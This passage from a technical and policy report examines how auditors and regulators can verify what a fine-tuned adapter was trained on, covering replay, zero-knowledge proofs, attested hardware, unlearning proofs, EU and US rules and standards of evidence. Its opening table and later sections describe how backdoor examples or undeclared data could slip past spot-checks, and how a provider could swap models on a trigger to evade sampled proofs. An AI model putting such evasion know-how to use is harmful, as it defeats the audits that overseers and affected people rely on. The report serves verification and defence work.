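| Joining the start of one run to the end of another, whose data stay secret | The weights jump at the join, and the model has not memorised the earlier batches |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The model has not memorised the batches it supposedly just trained on |
| Claiming data that the trainer skipped | Too many of the claimed examples show no memorisation |
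| Adding 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% of another kind, to one segment | The weight change is unusually large, and repeating the segment gives different weights |
| Adding a modest amount of data to a few segments | Nothing, unless the verifier happens to repeat those segments |

The last row matters most to the developer. If the supplier spread 500 undeclared files evenly over the run, repeating almost any segment should expose them. If the supplier put 20 backdoor examples into one of the 75 segments, repeating six random segments would find them 8% of the time. Choi and colleagues say this is why their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist until the model generates them. Since adapters tend to memorise less than fully trained models, the memorisation test may be weaker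 on them.

### Arithmetic that does not repeat

An honest supplier can also fail a replay, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of threads, and different processors split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on two types of processor can be about equally accurate and still make very different predictions.

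The differences build up over training. When Jia and colleagues repeated single training steps of an image classifier, the largest error was 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, it was about 95%. A verifier therefore has to check training in short segments and tolerate small errors, which lets a forger hide small changes.

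Fixing the order of every operation removes the need for a tolerance. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library that does this, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary computer with an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or only a central processor, and get the same bits. Exact replay reveals even one undeclared example if someone repeats the step that used it, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. Training ran 5.2 times slower than with standard software on the same machines, or 6.7 times slower including the hash computed at every step. All the training data are public, which the developer's supplier could not allow.

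That slowdown may be avoidable. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a program that reproduces an NVIDIA processor's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary computer. If the other operations in training could be reproduced exactly too, the supplier could train at normal speed and would only need to say which processor it used. A verifier could also rent the same hardware, and then training would only have to be repeatable on that hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system of its V4 model repeatable in this way, so it is possible even for very large models.

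### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay always requires showing the data to somebody. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier show that it carried out a computation correctly while hiding the private inputs. For one training step, the proof shows that applying the declared training rule to the old weights and the committed examples produces the committed new weights.

The supplier first rewrites the step as equations between whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but requires training in less convenient arithmetic. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the product is a sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a million terms take 20 rounds. In each round she sends a random number, the supplier replies with a short polynomial, and the remaining sum has half as many terms. With numbers as large as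 these systems use, a false sum would pass about once in 10⁷⁵ attempts. For functions that are not simple arithmetic, the supplier proves that each input and output appears as a pair in a public table.

The largest proofs of fine-tuning so far cover LoRA. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single training steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The proof hides the base model, the adapter and the training data. Each step used one example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

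Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. At 122 seconds per conversation, proving one pass over the supplier's 10,000 conversations would take 14 days on one processor, or 32 days if the commitments took another 156 seconds each time. Several processors could share the work, so a determined supplier could do this for a small adapter, but hardly for a large training run.

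Checking may also be slower than first reported. Liao and colleagues report that it takes under four seconds per step. Xia and colleagues ran the same system and found that checking took 14–31% as long as proving, which is at least 45 seconds for their longest step with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, checking 10,000 steps would take more than five days.

Liang and colleagues save computation by proving a finished model's loss on a text instead of proving its training. The supplier commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the text, and the supplier proves the loss. For 512 tokens, they estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though they timed only the main operations and not a complete proof. A novelist could use this to get a trustworthy loss for her chapter from a model whose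 weights she can't see, but that loss would still have all the weaknesses of a membership test. *ZKPROV* (2025) also skips the individual training steps, and ties a model to a dataset that some authority has signed. Without the steps, it is hard to see how a verifier could rule out additional data.

### Proofs of unlearning

The same tools can prove that a supplier retrained without a patient's messages. In *zkUnlearner*, the supplier commits to a list of bits, one per record, and proves that it trained on the records with those bits applied. Setting a bit to zero removes that record's effect, and outsiders can't see which records were removed or how many.

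To prevent forging, the supplier selects the batches using a verifiable random function, whose output the supplier can't choose but anyone can check. This safeguard fails if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted message, since training on the copy has almost the same effect. The supplier therefore also has to prove how similar each remaining example's effect is to the deleted message's, so the verifier can flag close matches.

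*ZK-APEX* (2025) considers proofs of full retraining impractical and instead proves that the supplier ran an approximate unlearning method. This gives the patient much weaker evidence. None of the approximate methods that Gulati and Wunder audited passed, and even a flawless proof that a supplier ran one of them would not have changed the result. For a small adapter, however, proving full retraining may be practical. At zkLoRA's lowest proving time, one pass over 999 remaining records would take 34 hours, plus the time for the commitments.

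### Attested hardware

Special hardware can keep the data hidden with far less computation. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that the machine's operator can't normally read or alter it. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. Checking this signature is called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection extends to graphics processors, with encrypted links between the chips and a separate signed report from each kind of chip.

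The supplier and the developer would first agree on a training program. It would read the files, recompute the root, load the base model, train the adapter, and sign a statement containing the hashes of all of these. The developer needs to see only the program and the statement.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures are for generating answers, and training may differ, but 7% is so far below a factor of a thousand that most suppliers would choose hardware. For older machines that protect only the central processor, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a small trusted program that runs there and rechecks random parts of the work done by an unprotected graphics processor.

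The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the design of the isolation, and whoever has physical access to the machine. Physical access is a serious problem if the supplier owns the computers, because the supplier has a reason to cheat. In that case, she should ask the supplier to train on machines run by a cloud company that neither of them controls. She also has to trust the program, so someone should read its code.

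### Proving that no file is on a banned list

Suppose a publisher wants proof that none of its 500 chapters is among the supplier's 10,000 files. The supplier can prove this using only hashes, by building a second tree with the file hashes in sorted order. If a chapter's hash begins with 7c41, the supplier reveals the entries on either side of where it would be, perhaps 7c3e and 7c46, and their paths to the root. The paths show that these entries are next to each other, so the chapter isn't there. Each chapter needs at most 30 hashes, so all 500 need at most 480 kilobytes.

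However, someone has to check that the whole tree is sorted and contains the same files as the first one. The hashes in it also have to leave out the secret random strings, because a banned chapter would never match if they were included. Without those strings, anyone can test guesses about patients' messages. An attested program avoids both problems by comparing the files with the list before training on them, then adding the list's hash to its signed statement. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the hardware but would take much more computation.

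The result would be strong evidence for a narrow claim. One extra space changes a chapter's hash, so the program should ignore spacing and compare every run of, say, 50 words. A paraphrase would still pass, and Ertan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can learn much the same material from a paraphrase. The supplier could also use another model trained on the banned chapters to write the files. Files that match nothing on any list can still teach a model something harmful.

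The record also has to cover every step from the base model to the finished adapter. If the supplier trains the adapter further after the program has signed its statement, the adapter's hash will change, but that reveals the extra training only if someone compares the new hash with the one in the statement.

### Matching the record to the deployed model

The developer can make that comparison in seconds by hashing the adapter file she received. If the supplier ships only a merged model, she should ask for the recorded adapter as well and merge it herself. A customer of a hosted service has no file to hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) identifies this gap in proofs of unlearning, which don't show that the provider replaced the old model with the new one.

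The provider could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, but Xia and colleagues list a proving time of 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model processing 2,048 tokens. It could instead prove only a random sample of answers that customers choose afterwards. If it used the wrong model for 5% of answers, checking 100 of them would expose it 99.4% of the time. A provider that switched models only for one customer, or only when a trigger appeared, would probably escape detection. Attested hardware can cover every answer if the program serving the model also signs the hash of the weights it has loaded, and each customer's software refuses to connect when that hash differs from the one in the training record.

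## What regulators require and what standard of evidence they could apply

Few suppliers will keep a training record that others can check unless a customer or a law requires it. Under most current rules, regulators read documents about a model but rarely or never test it.

| Rule or commitment | What the firm provides | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: summary of training content | A public description of its main data sources | Nobody |
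| EU AI Act: model evaluations | Access to the model, if the European Commission demands it | The Commission or its appointed experts |
| EU data protection law: claims that a model is anonymous | Documents and the results of its own tests | Mainly the firm, while the authority reviews the results |
| US orders to delete a model | A written statement that it has deleted the model | Nobody |
| US commitment to hire outside auditors | An auditor in place by 31 December 2026 | Not yet clear |

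### The AI Act's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. For text, the provider ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The provider must also name the largest public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text. For a private dataset that is not publicly known, a general description is enough.

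A novelist could learn from the summary that a provider had copied a large book site, but not whether it had used her book. The Commission decided that a list of individual works would be more than a summary. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but does not check whether it used a particular work. Providers that break the rule can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

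One field requires a provider that trained on text from another general-purpose model to name that model if it is on the market. The name is useful for more than copyright because subliminal learning depends on which model wrote the data, so a tester could learn something from it that they could not learn from the examples.

Most suppliers of fine-tuned models will not have to fill in the form. In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission (2025) says that a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission suggests testing this by checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

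For a given model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the developer's supplier would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. The supplier's 10,000 conversations, at 500 tokens each and three passes, come to 15 million tokens, about 1/330,000 of that amount. A supplier that reached the threshold would only have to describe its own data and name the model it modified. The form's section on user data also excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

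The threshold spares small firms paperwork, but it is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can teach, because a few thousand examples of insecure code were enough to make some large models misaligned. The guidelines are also not binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Court could decide that a much smaller fine-tune had changed a model significantly.

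### The power to test a model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models. It may do so under Article 92 of the Act, reproduced by Better Regulation, when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks from the most capable models.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the European Commission can demand access to, including the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. Training data are not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission can request information separately.

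The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests. This makes it harder for the provider to learn the testers' prompts and train the model to pass the tests. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

These powers would support almost every test of weights and activations described so far, but the Commission may seldom use them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers available if discussions fail. The developer's supplier is not a provider under the guidelines, so the Commission could not use Article 92 to demand the supplier's adapter.

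### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law applies to firms of any size. If someone could obtain patients' personal data from an adapter, the adapter may count as personal data, in which case the supplier has duties to those patients. If the adapter is anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to it.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in its training set is insignificant. This applies both to data extracted from the model itself and to data revealed in answers to queries, whether or not the person asking wanted it. The assessment must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download may need harder tests than one that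 only employees can access.

The firm has to show that its model meets this standard. The authority reviews how the firm chose and filtered its data, what it did to limit memorisation, and who tested the model and how. The tests can include membership inference, extraction and attempts to reconstruct training records. The EDPB warns that passing them is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the firm tried. If the authority can't confirm that the firm's measures worked, it can find that the firm has failed to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record.

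The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, comes closer to an experiment. Suppose someone asks the adapter about a named patient and it answers that she has diabetes. The answer might be a guess based on how common diabetes is. The draft suggests comparing the result with that of a version made from the same data without her records, which applies the retraining reference to one person. If only the adapter trained on her records gives the answer, the answer depends on them.

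A firm that has destroyed its original data can't make this comparison, but under the draft it can argue instead that general knowledge would have been enough to draw the same conclusion. It may therefore be able to rely on weaker evidence than a firm that kept its data, although deletion also protects the patients.

An attack can succeed under the draft even if it identifies only one person, so a good average result does not prove anonymity. But the attacker must be reasonably confident about who that person is. In one of the draft's examples, an attack infers one employee's salary correctly, but the EDPB does not count this as identification because the attacker cannot tell which of the inferred salaries is right. Both the attack's precision and the number of correct inferences therefore matter, but the draft sets no threshold for either.

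### Model deletion and outside auditors in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 action against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users. In 2021, the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company, 90 days to delete its affected models. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) report that the order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information the company had collected.

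Under that wording, nobody has to measure how much the data influenced a model, because any use is enough. Unlearning would not satisfy the order, since the company has to delete the whole model. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement to the FTC. A false statement would have serious legal consequences, but a statement cannot prove that no copy survives. An outsider with a copy of the deleted model could compare its weights with those of the company's later models to check whether any was fine-tuned from it.

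*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy later spread to cases that did not involve unlawfully collected data. The FTC may now be moving away from the remedy. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas required no data deletion.

Outside auditors could provide a more direct check. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so it might not involve testing a model. The commitment is voluntary and does not cover small suppliers of adapters.

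### Who has to prove that a work was used

In a copyright case, the person who claims that a developer used her work normally has to prove it. Lawmakers in Europe have proposed reversing this burden. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for a rule that would presume a developer had used a work if the developer had not met its transparency duties. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would instead presume use once some evidence from a system's development, deployment or output made it plausible.

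The developer could rebut either presumption with evidence. The Parliament's resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the EU legislation needed to put it into effect. The French bill needs approval from both the Senate and the National Assembly to become law.

The main argument for a presumption is that the developer has the dataset and the novelist doesn't. When an adapter has been trained only lightly, tests on the finished model miss most of its training texts, so an honest claimant will often fail. A developer that keeps good records can answer a claim by searching them, and the prospect of facing such claims would encourage other developers to keep records.

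The main argument against shifting the burden of proof to developers is that weak evidence would trigger many false claims. Suppose a membership test detects 17.6% of the texts used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, as Ilić and colleagues found for a Llama-2 adapter. If one in 100 of the texts tested was used, only 15% of the flagged texts were. In the other 85% of cases, a developer would have to prove that it had not used the text. A small firm might find it cheaper to pay, and a firm that had deleted patients' data for good reasons might have no data left to search.

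A presumption would be fairer if courts accepted several kinds of rebuttal. An expert bound to secrecy could search the dataset for copies and paraphrases, and could check that it was the right dataset if the supplier had committed to it before training. For a small adapter, repeating the whole training run and getting the same weights would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the declared files were enough to produce the adapter. Courts should not count a negative membership test as a rebuttal, because such tests miss so much.

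The supplier cannot search the base model's training data, so it could not rebut a presumption that covered those data. It should therefore also have a defence if it can show that the base model reproduces the disputed passage. A claim about that passage would then be a matter for the base model's maker.

### Known error rates in court

American federal courts decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. A judge can consider:

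- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed and published it
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for using it
- whether specialists in the field generally accept it

The factors are not a checklist, and evidence that meets them can still be too weak to win a case. The error-rate factor is the hardest for tests of training data to meet. Canaries meet it by design, but the error rate of an ordinary membership score is measured only on other texts.

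Paraphrasing mostly makes a membership test miss texts that the developer used. It does not make a positive result less trustworthy, just as gloves defeat fingerprinting without making a matching fingerprint less reliable. Ertan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue from *Daubert* that a membership test cannot be reliable evidence if a developer can defeat it by paraphrasing. The poisoning attacks that Mangaokar and colleagues demonstrated are a more serious objection to admitting a positive result, because they can cause false alarms.

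The error rate can also decide whether a claimant has met the civil standard, which is that her claim is more likely true than not. With a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, a positive result changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × t/f

Suppose other evidence puts the chance that a supplier used a book at 10%, and the test detects 20% of the books that were used. With a false positive rate of 1%, a positive result raises the chance to 69%. With a rate of 3%, it raises the chance to only 43%, and the claimant loses. If she has only 100 comparable unused books to test, she can't show that the rate is much below 3%, even if the test flags none of them.

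### A graded standard of evidence

No regulator has adopted a standard that links the strength of the evidence to its intended use. The three-level standard below is analysis, not law, and its figures are judgements about acceptable risk.

An inquiry only requires the supplier to answer questions and preserve its data, so a false positive rate of up to 5% may be tolerable. The verifier can support that rate by testing 59 clean controls and getting no false alarms. The 5% should apply to the whole complaint, because a publisher who tested 10,000 unused articles separately at that rate would start about 500 groundless inquiries.

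For a civil finding, the false positive rate should be below 1%, which takes about 300 clean controls to show. The other side's expert should be able to repeat the test and get the same result.

A certificate claims that a behaviour or text is absent, so its miss rate matters most. That rate should be below 5%. Showing this requires detecting the behaviour or text in every one of at least 59 test models like the one being examined.

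The table applies these levels to the four questions. Each cell gives the access and the main control.

| Question | Inquiry | Civil finding | Certificate | Test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What subject or behaviour did the fine-tuning teach? | Generated text, compared with the base model's answers | Both checkpoints, with a behaviour that recurs on new prompts and is absent from clean fine-tunes | Both checkpoints and the training record, with test models for every behaviour named | After any change to the weights or system prompt |
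| Was a particular text in the training set? | Token probabilities from both models, with matched unused texts | A long passage that only the fine-tune reproduces, a canary, or the dataset itself | The complete training record, searched for copies and paraphrases | After any further training |
| Did unlearning remove a record or a body of knowledge? | Generated text that still contains it | Extraction of the record, or recovery of the knowledge through brief training that does not teach it to a control model | For a record, verified retraining without it. For knowledge, the weights and relearning tests up to a stated budget | After fine-tuning or compression, and when stronger attacks appear |
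| Did the fine-tuning teach anything undeclared? | An unexplained difference from the base model | An undeclared behaviour that clean fine-tunes lack, or an undeclared file in the record | Only for a stated list of behaviours, never for "nothing else" | When researchers find a new kind of hidden behaviour |

Some evidence does not need hundreds of controls. If an auditor finds the disputed book in the supplier's dataset, she only needs to establish that the dataset is genuine. When evaluating an unlearning method, she should also check the test itself on a retrained model, as Gulati and Wunder do. They warn that an auditor who cannot run even a representative set of such controls cannot offer the same level of evidence.

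The certificates for behaviours and dangerous knowledge are the most likely to go out of date, so they should carry an expiry date and a list of the attacks tried.

### A firm that says its adapter contains no patient records

Suppose the developer's supplier tells a regulator that its adapter contains no patient records. This could mean that no patient's messages were in the training set, or that some were but nobody can recover them from the adapter. The regulator should first require the supplier to say which it means, because the two claims need different evidence.

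If the supplier claims that it used no patients' messages, the training record is the main evidence. An auditor bound to secrecy might read 300 of the 10,000 files, chosen at random, and find no patient's words. She could then be 95% confident that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 files contained any. To support a claim of none, she has to search them all. She should also ask how the files were written, because a model trained on real messages could have copied details from them into supposedly invented ones. Finally, she has to confirm that these files produced the adapter on sale, by repeating the training or checking a signed record of it.

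Tests on the adapter can disprove this claim but can provide little support for it. For example, the claim would be disproved if the model with the adapter wrote out a real patient's message that the base model cannot reproduce.

Suppose the supplier admits that it used messages from 2,000 patients but says the adapter is anonymous. The auditor has to consider who might attack it and what they already know. Someone at the clinic could have thousands of messages to test, while a stranger may have none. The EDPB's draft also treats membership in the training set as a possible disclosure. If every conversation came from patients with one illness, finding that an ordinary message about an appointment was in the set would reveal a diagnosis.

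Imagine an attacker with one message from each of 20,000 people, including the 2,000 in the training set. If the membership test works as well as it did on the Llama-2 adapter, these are the results:

| False positive rate | Patients correctly flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 352 | 180 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 18 | 83% |

The test misses most of the patients at both thresholds. But at the stricter one, the attacker can correctly identify 86 of them, and about five in six of the attacker's identifications are right, so the supplier could hardly call the risk insignificant for every patient. Medical messages may be easier or harder to detect than the news text in the original experiment, so the auditor would have to measure these rates on the adapter itself.

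She could do this by training, say, 64 more adapters, each on the messages of a random half of the patients. Each patient's messages would then be in the training data of about 32 adapters and missing from the rest. For each patient, the auditor could compare the two groups of adapters on their membership scores, their answers about the patient and their chances of reciting the patient's messages. This would give her the comparison described in the EDPB's draft without a separate training run for each of the 2,000 patients. The auditor should look most closely at the patients with the largest differences, since someone with a rare disease may be much easier to identify than the average patient.

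If she finds no difference that an attacker could use, she could certify that the listed attacks, run on a particular date against the adapter with a particular hash, did not identify any of the 2,000 patients. The supplier could use the certificate as evidence of anonymity, but it could not truthfully advertise that no patient's messages were used.

If the results are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A patient who sues for damages, claiming that the adapter leaked her messages, would probably lose because she has to prove the leak. In a data protection investigation, the same results would count against the supplier, which has to demonstrate that the adapter is anonymous. The supplier would then have to treat the adapter as personal data or retrain it without the patients' messages.
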